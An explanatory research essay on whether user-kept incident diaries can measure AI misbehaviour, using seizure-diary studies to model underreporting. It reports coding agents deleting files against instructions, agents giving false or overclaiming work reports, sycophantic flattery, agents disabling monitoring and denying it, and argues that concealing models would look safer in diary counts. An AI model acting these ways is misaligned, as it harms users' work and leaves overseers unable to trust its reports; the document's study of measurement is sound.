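# Can user-kept incident diaries measure AI misbehaviour in everyday use?

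## What an incident diary is and what it could be asked to measure

An incident diary is a record that users of an AI system keep over days or weeks, with an entry for each time the system misbehaves. Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on its own. The programmer tells the agent to delete only the files it has created, but it deletes all the project's code. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe such a case, one of 290 public reports they collected of coding agents misusing files. The programmer's diary entry would give the time, the product, the instruction, what the agent did and what it told the programmer afterwards.

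One such entry is an anecdote, but a few hundred, from people who also noted how much they used the system, might be enough to count incidents, compare models or track changes after release.

Researchers have reason to want such a record because other sources have gaps. Much of the evidence on AI misbehaviour comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers watch how a model acts in a constructed situation. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists the usual objections to these tests: a model may pick up signs that it is being tested and act differently, some scenarios are artificial or steer the model towards the bad behaviour, and the tests cannot establish how common the behaviour is in real use. Psychologists have argued for decades about the same gap between laboratory and everyday behaviour. In *Why Researchers Should Think “Real-World”*, Reis (2011) recalls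 the usual defence of the laboratory, that experiments show "what can happen" as opposed to "what does happen". Developers hold logs of real use, but outsiders seldom see them. Outsiders can, however, ask users about at least their own side of the conversation.

A one-time survey is easier to run than a diary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) described five types of agent failure to participants and asked whether they had met each one many times, several times, once or twice, or not at all. An answer of "several times" doesn't show when the failures happened or out of how many uses. In a diary, people recall each incident separately, soon after it happens.

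### Three ways to keep the record

The method is much older than AI. In the 1920s J. C. Flügel asked nine adults to note their pleasant and unpleasant feelings, ideally every hour, for 30 days. According to the review *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life*, Flügel rejected retrospective judgement because people's current mood affects it. Such studies stayed rare while participants had to remember to fill in paper forms. Pagers changed that by prompting participants, and handheld computers and smartphones later handled both prompting and recording, as O’Brien, Dozo and colleagues (2024) recount in *SEMA3*. In a 1970s study, 25 adolescents carried pagers through a normal week and made 753 reports in response to random beeps.

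Psychologists call this experience sampling, or ecological momentary assessment. People make repeated short reports in daily life, close to the events. In *Methods to Assess Social Comparison Processes Within Persons in Daily Life*, Arigo, Mogle and colleagues (2020) note that researchers tend to use "ecological momentary assessment" for several reports a day and "daily diary" for one.

Wheeler and Reis (1991), in *Self‐Recording of Everyday Life Events*, sorted diaries into three designs by what triggers an entry. In an event-contingent diary, the participant makes an entry whenever a defined event happens. In a signal-contingent diary, the participant answers prompts that arrive at unpredictable times. Conner and Lehman (2012), in *Getting Started*, say the usual range is four to ten prompts a day, commonly sent at one random moment in each of several equal blocks of the day. In a fixed-interval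 diary, the participant reports at set times, most often every evening for one to four weeks.

Conner and Lehman treat the expected frequency of the event as the key to choosing between them. Random prompts suit things that are nearly always going on, such as mood, but miss rare events. Suppose the programmer works with an agent for eight hours a day and meets one misbehaviour every five working days. Six prompts a day, each asking about the previous ten minutes, cover one hour in eight, so the diary would catch about one misbehaviour every 40 working days. An evening form covers the whole day but relies on memory, and Courtney and Dunton (2026), in *Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research*, warn that intense or personally relevant experiences are easier to recall than others. The programmer would report a deleted project on the evening form but might forget a small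 false statement made at ten in the morning.

That leaves the event-contingent design as the natural one for misbehaviour, but researchers can't see when a participant fails to log an event, as they can when a participant ignores a prompt. An empty week may mean that the model didn't misbehave or that the participant lost interest in logging. An article in The Psychologist also notes that compliance is harder to establish when the event itself is the trigger. Time stamps are of limited help because they show when the participant wrote the entry, but not how long after the event that was. Researchers can combine designs. Conner and Lehman describe a two-week study whose participants made an entry after each relevant event and also filled in a nightly form. For AI, the nightly form could at least confirm that the participant was still taking part.

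### Misbehaviour and its look-alikes

An event-contingent diary needs a clearly defined event. From here on, "misbehaviour" means an AI system acting against its user's instructions or interests, or misleading the user. It does not include honest errors. This distinction is often hard to apply because very different causes can produce the same visible result, such as a missing file.

Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an explicit instruction. In one, the agent's own explanation was that it gets absorbed in the problem and skips checking the rules, which is misbehaviour. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 may have made an honest error when it deleted home directories in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the model had tried to redefine a system variable to set up a temporary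 folder and had mistakenly deleted the real home directory. That diagnosis is the developer's own, and a user who found the directory empty could hardly have made it.

A product fault lies in the software around the model. In the forum thread *Cursor delete files*, a user of the code editor Cursor described files vanishing or reverting to older versions right after the editor lost its connection to the model. The user suspected the connection, but the post doesn't establish the cause. User misunderstanding covers cases where the wording allowed a reading the user did not intend. In another thread, *Source file deleted*, a user who disliked an agent's fix wrote "Remove that" and asked for a different one, and the agent removed the whole file.

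Careful judges will disagree about some cases. In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a user asked whether any changes were no longer needed and could go, and the agent deleted a 16-megabyte database dump. The user had not told it to delete anything, which suggests misbehaviour, but it is not absurd to read the question as a request. Other reports describe several events at once. In the post *CRITICAL*, a user complained that an agent had deleted a file without permission and tried to hide it. Cursor's staff split the complaint into a deletion that the user's settings allowed, a misleading reply that they attributed to the language model, and a mistake by the model about its own identity. A diary that counts entries would count this as one incident, although only the misleading reply is clearly misbehaviour.

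Users also cannot see some differences between incidents. Besides the 38 ignored instructions, Zhong and colleagues found 28 that had dropped out of the model's working text when the software compressed a long session. Both look like disobedience to the user, but in the second case the model no longer had the instruction. Across all 290 reports, they named the model as a cause in 168, the surrounding software in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. Many reports were given more than one cause.

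Much of what a study collects depends on how broadly it defines an incident. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, gave 12 researchers a "Misalignment Diary" for their work with language models and asked them to record moments when the response "didn't quite fit the situation". Participants mostly described unexpected responses and breakdowns in the task or the social exchange. These entries were suitable for preparing design workshops, which was the diary's purpose, but a count of them would measure disappointment rather than misbehaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines failure similarly broadly, including anything that violates a user's expectations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were stricter and set their automated classifier to label doubtful cases "mundane error" by default. That rule excludes weak cases but also discards some real ones.

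### Exposure and the ways a count goes wrong

Even if the definition holds, converting a count of diary entries into a rate requires a measure of exposure, the amount of AI use in which misbehaviour could have occurred. A convenient unit is the interaction, meaning one request and everything the system does in response. If two participants each log one misbehaviour in two weeks, but one makes five requests a day and the other makes 200, the first has one entry in 70 interactions, about 14 per thousand. The second has one in 2,800, or fewer than 0.4 per thousand. The unit is rough, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to handle a request and a chatbot only one.

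People's exposure to AI varies widely. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 51% of US adults did not use AI chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less and 4% used them almost constantly. Use also varies between products. Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 97 concerned Anthropic's Claude Code, 61 Codex and 28 Microsoft's Copilot. Ranking the three from these counts would require knowing how much people used each.

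A diary can itself measure exposure if users log every use. Participants in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for four days, recording the model, why they chose it, the prompt and their satisfaction each time. Logging every use is a burden, and four days is a short time to observe rare events.

Diary entries also contain errors. Experience sampling was developed largely to study moods and social encounters, on which the participant is often the best authority. Wheeler and Reis observed that self-recording requires researchers to accept reality as respondents define it. Researchers can't do that when measuring misbehaviour, because whether an agent had an instruction and acted against it is a fact about the agent, and the participant can be wrong about it. They therefore need to check the diary against a reference record, such as a transcript.

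Researchers who know which interactions contained misbehaviour can calculate three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviours that participants log. The false-entry rate is the share of interactions without misbehaviour that participants log as misbehaviour. Precision is the share of entries that are real misbehaviours. Sensitivity may well be low. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of AI failures, although some of those users may have noticed and said nothing. Zhong and colleagues report that users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports where this was known. But harm such as a missing file is easy to notice, and public reports mostly exist because somebody noticed.

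Other errors come from the act of reporting. Recall bias is systematic error in reporting events from memory. Reactivity is a change caused by being asked to report, and Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, distinguish changes in what people do from changes in how they report it. For example, after logging two deletions, a participant may restrict the agent's permissions, which is a change in behaviour, or start to see clumsy answers as deceit, which is a change in reporting. Fatigue is a decline in the number or care of entries as a study goes on. Selective reporting is the tendency for some kinds of incident or user to produce more reports than others.

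### Four uses, from easiest to hardest

The least demanding use of an incident diary is to show that a behaviour occurs at all. A single entry is enough if a transcript or file log supports it and reviewers can rule out similar-looking events. This use does not depend on exposure or high sensitivity, because a diary that misses 95% of cases can still record one that shows the behaviour occurs, although it cannot show that a behaviour never happens.

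Comparing models requires a measure of exposure for each model, and users who give the models similar work. Participants must also log the same share of each model's misbehaviour (equal sensitivity), though researchers don't need to know what that share is. For example, if model A misbehaves four times per thousand interactions and model B twice, and participants log half of the cases for each, the diary shows two and one. A still looks twice as bad. False entries, however, change the ratio. If participants also log one false entry per thousand interactions for each model, the diary shows three and two, and A looks only one and a half times as bad.

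Equal sensitivity is a strong assumption for misbehaviour in particular, because some misbehaviour consists of misleading the person who keeps the diary. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, the agent gave a false account of what had happened. A model that hides its misbehaviour well would collect fewer entries than one that hides it badly, and would therefore appear to behave better.

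To follow a trend, researchers need the way people use AI and report incidents to stay steady over months. This is harder than comparing models, since the same people can use two models in the same week. If participants grew tired of reporting, the model would seem to improve. If news coverage made them more alert, it would seem to get worse, and the same might happen if they began handing agents longer tasks. Comparing the incident count with a benchmark series helps a little. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents found on the social network X with a 1.7-fold rise in posts flagged as possible reports.

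Estimating how often misbehaviour happens is the most demanding use. The number of entries depends on the true rate, the exposure, the sensitivity and the false-entry rate, and these unknowns don't cancel out. Researchers therefore need values for the last three, from participants who resemble the users the estimate is about. Two entries per thousand interactions could mean a true rate of two per thousand if participants catch everything and log nothing else, ten if they catch one case in five, or almost none if most of the entries are honest errors.

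## How a misbehaviour becomes a diary entry, or fails to

The right way to read a count of diary entries depends on how incidents get into the diary. Five steps and one equation describe that process. The probabilities in the steps and the figures for two illustrative AI models, A and B, are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements.

### Five steps from event to entry

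Suppose an agent reports that it ran all the tests when it ran only half of them. The false report can reach the diary only if it leaves a trace the user could see. The user must then notice the trace, judge the report to be misbehaviour, remember it until there is time to write, and make the entry.

*Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures* (Neely and Ström, 2026) gives a similar list for people logging unpleasant sounds and smells. The participant has to notice the event, decide it is worth reporting, interrupt what they are doing, open the app and finish the entry. That list can start with noticing because a smell nobody perceives is not unpleasant. AI misbehaviour can happen without the user having any chance to perceive it, so the list for AI has to start one step earlier, with whether the user could have perceived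 the misbehaviour.

Each step has a probability that is conditional on the steps before it. A noticing probability of 0.7 means that users notice 70% of the misbehaviours that left a visible trace, not 70% of all misbehaviours. The product of the five probabilities is the sensitivity, *s*:

*s* = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.20

| Step | Illustrative probability | Remaining out of 1,000 misbehaviours |
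|---|---|---|
| Leaves a visible trace | 0.6 | 600 |
| User notices it | 0.7 | 420 |
| User judges that it counts | 0.8 | 336 |
| User remembers it until logging | 0.9 | 302 |
| User records it | 0.66 | 200 |

Each step between a misbehaviour and a diary entry loses at most 40% of the cases that reach it, but together the steps lose four in five. Epidemiologists do the same calculation for infections. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor and 55% of those cases reach the authorities. In that example, 1,000 reported cases represent roughly 3,400 infections.

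**Visible trace.** Developers who hand an agent a long task may see little besides its closing report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the previous version, and the new one had not started.

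Omissions are harder still to see. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Some of these reports may be honest errors, but the spread suggests that visibility varies by model, so researchers can't measure it once and reuse the result. Users can also discover an omission late. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a user describes finding out only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

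**Noticing.** People can miss a problem that is in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that passed the automatic checks. The code was on the screen, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory test. But many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither was likely to expose the fault. Even when a participant's own test did expose it, they sometimes misread the result.

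Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the faults, depending on the task, so a single probability of noticing would obscure a lot of variation. Confidence ratings would not reveal the misses, because in 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. These faults were planted programming errors rather than misbehaviour, but a user has to spot a false claim in much the same way.

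**Judging that it counts.** A user may see exactly what the system did and approve of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Potential for distortion is not the same as misbehaviour, and some users may have been right to be pleased. But a user who is glad to hear a false confirmation is unlikely to log it.

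**Remembering and recording.** Neely and Ström told participants to log events as soon as practical, but not to interrupt activities such as driving. Of 104 people who could use the app over three months, 37 logged at least one event, and 28 of those 37 said afterwards that they had experienced others they did not log. Participants received no reminders or payment, so a diary study that provided both should lose fewer events. But even if participants in the illustrative chain remembered and recorded everything they judged to be misbehaviour, sensitivity would rise from 0.20 to only 0.34, because the other losses occur before this stage.

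### From sensitivity to an expected count

Let *N* be the number of interactions, *p* the share of them that contain a misbehaviour and *f* the false-entry rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an interaction contains at most one misbehaviour and leads to at most one entry. There are then *Np* misbehaviours, of which participants log a share *s*. There are *N*(1 − *p*) interactions without misbehaviour, of which participants wrongly log a share *f*. Adding the two gives the expected number of entries, *D*:

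*D* = *N*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same study. The count in any one study will scatter around it.

If model A misbehaves in 2% of 10,000 interactions, there are 200 misbehaviours and 9,800 other interactions. Participants log 40 of the misbehaviours if sensitivity is 20%, and about ten of the other interactions if the false-entry rate is 0.1%. The diary then contains about 50 entries.

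A false-entry rate of one in a thousand makes one entry in five false, because interactions without misbehaviour are 49 times as common as those with it. At a rate of five in a thousand, there would be 49 false entries and 40 real ones.

### Why the count does not reveal the rate

Now suppose researchers have the 50 entries and the 10,000 interactions, and want to know how often the model misbehaved. Even if they know that the false-entry rate is 0.1%, very different situations fit:

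| True misbehaviour rate | Misbehaviours | Sensitivity | Real entries | False entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 100% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 2% | 200 | 20% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 4% | 400 | 10% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 9 | 49 |

Collecting more data does not help separate *p* from *s*. Let *q* be the probability that an interaction leads to an entry, so that *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If interactions are independent of each other, the number of entries in *N* interactions follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin. This distribution depends only on *N* and *q*. Two combinations of *p* and *s* that give the same *q* therefore give every possible count the same probability, so a diary of any length cannot favour one over the other.

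Many combinations of misbehaviour rate and sensitivity fit the same count. Rearranging the formula gives *s* = [*q* − (1 − *p*)*f*] / *p*. With 50 entries in 10,000 interactions and *f* at 0.1%, the misbehaviour rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if participants recorded every misbehaviour, to 100%. That minimum depends on knowing the false-entry rate. If *f* could be 0.5%, the minimum would be zero, because a model that never misbehaved would also produce 50 entries.

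Other fields have the same problem. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes it as the difficulty of telling many events with a low reporting rate from few events with a high one. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove a version of it for city residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. Their solution uses duplicate reports. Several residents often report the same tree, and once the first report has established that the problem exists, the rate at which duplicates arrive shows how readily people in that area report. AI incident diaries seldom contain duplicates because usually only one person sees the incident, though a team sharing one coding agent might be an exception.

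To solve this problem, researchers need a reference record as well as background information about participants. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) explains that the statistics cannot automatically show whether a characteristic goes with more events or with better reporting. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the researchers had planted the same number for everyone. Had these people kept diaries, the beginners would have recorded fewer faults, and their agent would have seemed better.

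### When the worse model looks better

Model B misbehaves in 3% of interactions, 1.5 times model A's rate, but it conceals more. Only 24% of its misbehaviours leave a trace the user could see, compared with 60% for A. The probabilities for the other four steps are the same as for A, so sensitivity falls to 0.24 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.66, or about 8%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
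| Misbehaviour rate, *p* | 2% | 3% |
| Misbehaviours | 200 | 300 |
| Visible trace | 60% | 24% |
| Sensitivity, *s* | 20% | 8% |
| Real entries | 40 | 24 |
| False entries, at *f* = 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| Expected entries, *D* | 50 | 34 |

Model B has 100 more misbehaviours but 16 fewer entries. Counts this small could easily differ by 16 through chance, so a careful researcher might decline to rank the models. Ten times as many interactions would give about 498 entries against 337, a gap far too large for chance, and researchers would wrongly become confident that Model B misbehaves less.

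With the other numbers unchanged, B looks better whenever fewer than about 40% of its misbehaviours leave a visible trace, and at about 40% the two models produce equal counts. This threshold is well above the share assumed here.

With equal *s* and *f*, the comparison would have worked, because the difference in entries per interaction is then

*D*<sub>B</sub>/*N*<sub>B</sub> − *D*<sub>A</sub>/*N*<sub>A</sub> = (*s* − *f*)(*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)

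If participants are more likely to log a misbehaviour than an interaction without one, *s* − *f* is positive and the model that misbehaves more gets more entries. At a sensitivity of 20% for both models, model B would have had about 70 entries to model A's 50.

Researchers can also compare A and B when the diaries' sensitivities differ, if they know the ratio between those sensitivities. Suppose they know that participants catch A's misbehaviours two and a half times as readily as B's, and that each diary contains about ten false entries. Subtracting the false entries from totals of 50 and 34 leaves 40 for A and 24 for B. Multiplying B's 24 by 2.5 gives 60, so the true ratio of B's misbehaviours to A's is 60 to 40, or three to two. The researchers don't need to know either sensitivity itself.

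Some differences in sensitivity come from the people who report. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that English hospitals' rates of incident reports were unrelated to their mortality or patient satisfaction, but were somewhat higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting. They advise against using reporting rates to assess safety. An AI diary study can deal with differences between reporters by giving the same participants both models, in random order and for similar work, so that each model has the same mix of diligent and careless reporters.

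None of this removes the effect of concealment, which depends on the model. Randomly assigning users to models balances the users, but model B still hides more from every one of them. Deception may also lower more than one probability in the chain. A false report of success removes the trace, and a confident tone may discourage the user from checking. If the user does find something, a plausible excuse or denial can make it pass for an honest error. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent denied having weakened a safety monitoring system. If B's excuses also cut the share of noticed incidents that users judge to be misbehaviour from 0.8 to 0.6, its sensitivity would drop to 6% and its count to about 28.

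OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before release, the company ran an A/B test, which compares how users respond to the old and new versions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. Thumbs-up ratings are not incident reports, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything, but users favoured the worse version because they found the fault itself pleasing.

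By the same arithmetic, diary counts make a more candid model look worse. If a version of model A misbehaved just as often but usually admitted it, so that 90% of its misbehaviours left a visible trace, its sensitivity would be 30% and it would receive about 70 entries, more than A and twice as many as B. If buyers or regulators ranked models by diary entries, a developer could improve its model's ranking by training it to admit less.

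### When users learn what to look for

Diary entries can also show a trend in misbehaviour only if users' ability to notice it stays constant, and practice alone can change that ability. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had performed after the first three tasks, then gave them three more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They had become better at recognising faults, though they did not check more often. A diary of the faults they caught would have made the agent seem to be getting worse, even though the number of faults had barely changed.

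In the illustrative chain, suppose users of model A get better at noticing misbehaviour, and the probability of noticing rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Sensitivity then rises from 20% to about 26%, and the expected count from 50 to 61, with no change in the model. If the developer meanwhile cut the misbehaviour rate by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, the expected count would be 48, so the diaries would show almost no improvement.

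Attention can also fade quickly. Participants in the experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a failure the checks had flagged, but only 1 of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that one conspicuous failure could produce a short burst of diary entries about other faults. Gibbons and colleagues expect a similar effect in disease surveillance, with outbreaks and heavy media coverage making people with symptoms more likely to see a doctor.

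We cannot tell these explanations apart by collecting a longer series of counts. For disease surveillance, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) shows that models with different reporting probabilities can fit the same series almost equally well, so we generally cannot tell from the series which probability is right.

Sensitivity can drift even if users behave as before, because it is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose participants log 35% of unwanted deletions and 5% of the model's false reports. If model A produces 100 of each, overall sensitivity is 20%. If a new version produces 50 deletions and 150 false reports, sensitivity falls to 12.5% and the number of diary entries falls from 40 to 25, although the total number of misbehaviours is the same.

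In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counted the episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent per user message, but a growing share of them involved agents inaccurately reporting their own work. The agents may well have improved, but users don't object to a false report they believe, so some of the decline could also come from failures that users had become less able to see.

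## Diaries checked against an independent record

Researchers need a reference record to measure the diaries' sensitivity rather than assume it is 20%. Epilepsy researchers use video-EEG, in which electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain activity of a seizure (electroencephalography, or EEG) while a camera films the patient. Specialists then compare the recording with what the patient reported. Seizures are a useful parallel to AI misbehaviour because they come at irregular times and the person who has one often doesn't know it.

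### Seizures that patients don't report

Hoppe, Poepel and Elger (2007), in *Epilepsy*, asked 91 hospital patients to write down every seizure they had during video-EEG monitoring. The patients failed to document 55.5% of the 582 seizures recorded. They missed 26% of the seizures that left them aware and 73% of those that impaired their awareness. They missed 32% of the seizures they had while awake and 86% of those they had while asleep.

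The study tested whether patients left seizures out of their diaries because they forgot to write them down. Staff reminded a randomly chosen group every day to document their seizures, and that group did no better than the others. A trial of 91 patients could have missed a small benefit. Still, Hoppe and colleagues concluded that the patients did not know they had had the seizures, which reminders cannot change.

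These figures show how a count can fall while the number of events stays the same. Patients documented 68% of their waking seizures and 14% of those during sleep. Suppose a patient has 100 seizures, half of them during sleep. The diary will show about 41. If a drug prevents no seizures but moves half of the waking ones into sleep, the diary will show about 28, and the drug will appear to have prevented a third of them. For this reason, Hoppe and colleagues argue that a drug trial can use patients' counts only if EEG monitoring of a subsample shows that the accuracy of the counts has not changed.

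A much larger study found the same weakness at night. Schulze-Bonhage, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Cyclical underreporting of seizures in patient-based seizure documentation*, examined the records of hospital patients who had a button in bed to press whenever they felt a seizure. Patients pressed it for only 24.1% of more than 29,000 seizures. Recorded seizures centred on about 5:30 a.m., while the ones patients reported centred on 2:45 p.m. A doctor who used the patients' reports to time medication would have timed it for the wrong part of the day.

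A diary would probably capture a larger share of seizures than 24.1%. The researchers counted only button presses from three minutes before a seizure's onset to seven minutes after it, so they would have missed a report made an hour later, once the patient had recovered. Patients with very many seizures also dominate the total. When the researchers included at most five seizures per patient, the share reported rose to 35.4%.

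A diary with this gap at night can still support some comparisons. *Epileptic Seizure Cycles* points out that early neurologists discovered seizure cycles lasting several days from handwritten records, long before EEG. A patient who misses most night-time seizures does so every week, so the diary can still show that one week was worse than another. It cannot show whether nights are worse than days, because the patient is less able to notice seizures at night.

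Hospital patients may not be typical, partly because doctors often reduce their medication to provoke seizures. Nurse, French and colleagues (2026), in *Tonic–clonic seizures captured during ambulatory video-EEG are frequently unreported*, studied 130 people who had convulsions while being monitored at home. Convulsions are the most conspicuous kind of seizure, yet patients and carers did not report 340 of the 754 (45%), even though technicians asked about missing events when the patients returned the equipment.

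Some of these patients may have known about their seizures. Of the 61 who left at least one convulsion unreported, 18 made no diary entries, and Nurse and colleagues could not tell whether these 18 were unaware of their seizures or just didn't use the diary. The researchers also suggest that some patients may hold back reports to keep their driving licences. A programmer would have a similar motive if the employer would withdraw a coding agent on learning of its misbehaviour.

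A very incomplete diary is good enough for some purposes. Practical Neurology's *The Secrets Inside Self-Reported Seizure Diaries* describes a simulation of 100,000 patients whose doctors adjusted their medication over ten years. Most patients received reasonable care as long as they reported at least 10% of their seizures. A doctor needs far fewer reports to know that seizures are continuing than to count them.

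### Reports without a seizure

Patients also report seizures that the recording does not show. Hannon, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Over- and underreporting of seizures*, examined 3,407 home recordings, each lasting three to seven days. Patients reported 36% of their 5,739 epileptic seizures. They also reported more than 12,000 episodes in which neither the video nor the EEG showed any change. Only about 12% of all the episodes they reported were epileptic seizures.

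This low precision is largely due to who was in the study. Doctors had ordered most of the recordings to make a diagnosis, and only 22% of the recordings contained an epileptic seizure. Any report from someone who has no seizures is false. Among patients with confirmed focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain, about 57% of reports were correct.

Precision in an AI diary would depend in the same way on how often the model misbehaves. With the earlier sensitivity of 20% and false-entry rate of 0.1%, 80% of the entries are real if a model misbehaves in 2% of interactions, but only 17% are real if it misbehaves in 0.1%, even though the participants are just as careful. Researchers who check a sample of entries about one model therefore can't apply the resulting precision to a different model, or to a later version that behaves better.

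Some of the unmatched reports may have been real seizures, since scalp electrodes can miss activity deep in the brain, as Hannon and colleagues note. But patients also reported unmatched episodes during sleep, which they must have woken up to log or remembered the next morning. The researchers think irrelevant symptoms are a more likely explanation, because people seldom remember seizures in their sleep so well.

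Other patients have kept much more precise diaries. *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary* (Zabler, Swinnen and colleagues, 2024) studied 89 hospital patients with focal epilepsy who kept a diary on paper or in a phone app. In the main analysis, 86% of the app entries matched a seizure on the recording, compared with 67% of the paper entries. The two groups reported almost the same share of their seizures, 59% with the app and 60% on paper.

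The app may not have caused the higher precision among its users. Patients chose their own diary, so the app may have attracted more careful people, and six paper users made most of that group's false entries. The app also sent a daily reminder, while paper users got none. App users still recorded no larger a share of their seizures than paper users did, which is consistent with Hoppe and colleagues' trial, where reminders did not help.

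The main analysis also left out 31 of the 89 patients. Of these, 23 had seizures but reported none, and eight reported only seizures that the recording did not confirm. With all 89 included, sensitivity falls to 47%, and precision falls to 80% for the app and 50% for paper. An AI study that analysed only participants with at least one real misbehaviour and at least one entry would likewise overstate how well its diary worked.

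In the longest comparison, *Real-world epilepsy monitoring with ultra-long-term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, Viana, Duun-Henriksen and colleagues (2025) placed electrodes under the scalps of ten people and followed them in daily life for up to 15 months. While the device was recording, it captured 754 seizures and the patients made 506 diary entries. The patients missed 52% of their seizures, but the totals alone suggest they missed only a third, because 140 of the entries matched no seizure.

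| Study | Setting and method of reporting | Seizures on the recording | Share that patients reported | Share of reports that were seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and colleagues | Hospital, written record | 582 | 45% | Not given |
| Schulze-Bonhage and colleagues | Hospital, button | 29,142 | 24% | Not given |
| Zabler and colleagues, all patients | Hospital, paper or app | 310 | 47% | 60% |
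| Hannon and colleagues | Home, app | 5,739 | 36% | About 12% |
| Nurse and colleagues, convulsions only | Home, mostly app | 754 | 55% | Not given |
| Viana and colleagues | Home, app | 754 | 48% | 72% |

These studies differ in their patients, the kinds of seizure and how close in time a report had to be to count as a match, so the table can't be used to rank the methods of reporting. Its percentages also don't measure how sensitive an AI diary would be. But no group reported much more than half of its seizures, even though most of these people knew that specialists were recording them and would check.

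### Differences between people

Diary accuracy can vary widely between people, which an average doesn't show. Viana and colleagues scored each person's diary with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into one number between 0 (no matches) and 1 (perfect agreement). Scores for their ten participants ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. One person's diary matched the recording almost entry for entry. Another person missed many seizures at night, so their diary showed a strong daily rhythm that was absent from the recording.

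In *Seizure reporting in older patients with developmental and epileptic encephalopathies*, Nurse, Cook and Dalic studied 108 recordings of people with severe epilepsies that begin in childhood. In most of the groups, diaries with more false reports contained fewer real seizures. If people differed mainly in how readily they report, diaries with more false reports would contain more real seizures too. Many diaries either included every seizure or had no false reports, but few did both. A diary with many entries is therefore not evidence that the person reported thoroughly.

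People with more seizures also seem to report a smaller share of them. In the study by Zabler and colleagues, sensitivity fell as seizure frequency rose (correlation −0.63). Some of this may come from how they selected patients. The analysis excluded empty diaries, which would have removed most people who had one seizure and missed it. Most of the remaining people with one seizure had therefore recorded it, which makes infrequent seizures look easier to catch than they are. The rise from 24.1% to 35.4% in the Freiburg hospital data, after the cap of five seizures per patient, does not have this problem and supports the same conclusion.

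If AI users behave like this, a diary will understate the difference between a good model and a bad one. Suppose one model misbehaves 10 times per thousand interactions and another 40 times. If users log half of the first model's misbehaviours but only a quarter of the second's, the diaries will show 5 incidents per thousand for the first and 10 for the second. The second model is four times as bad but will appear only twice as bad, even if it hides none of its misbehaviour.

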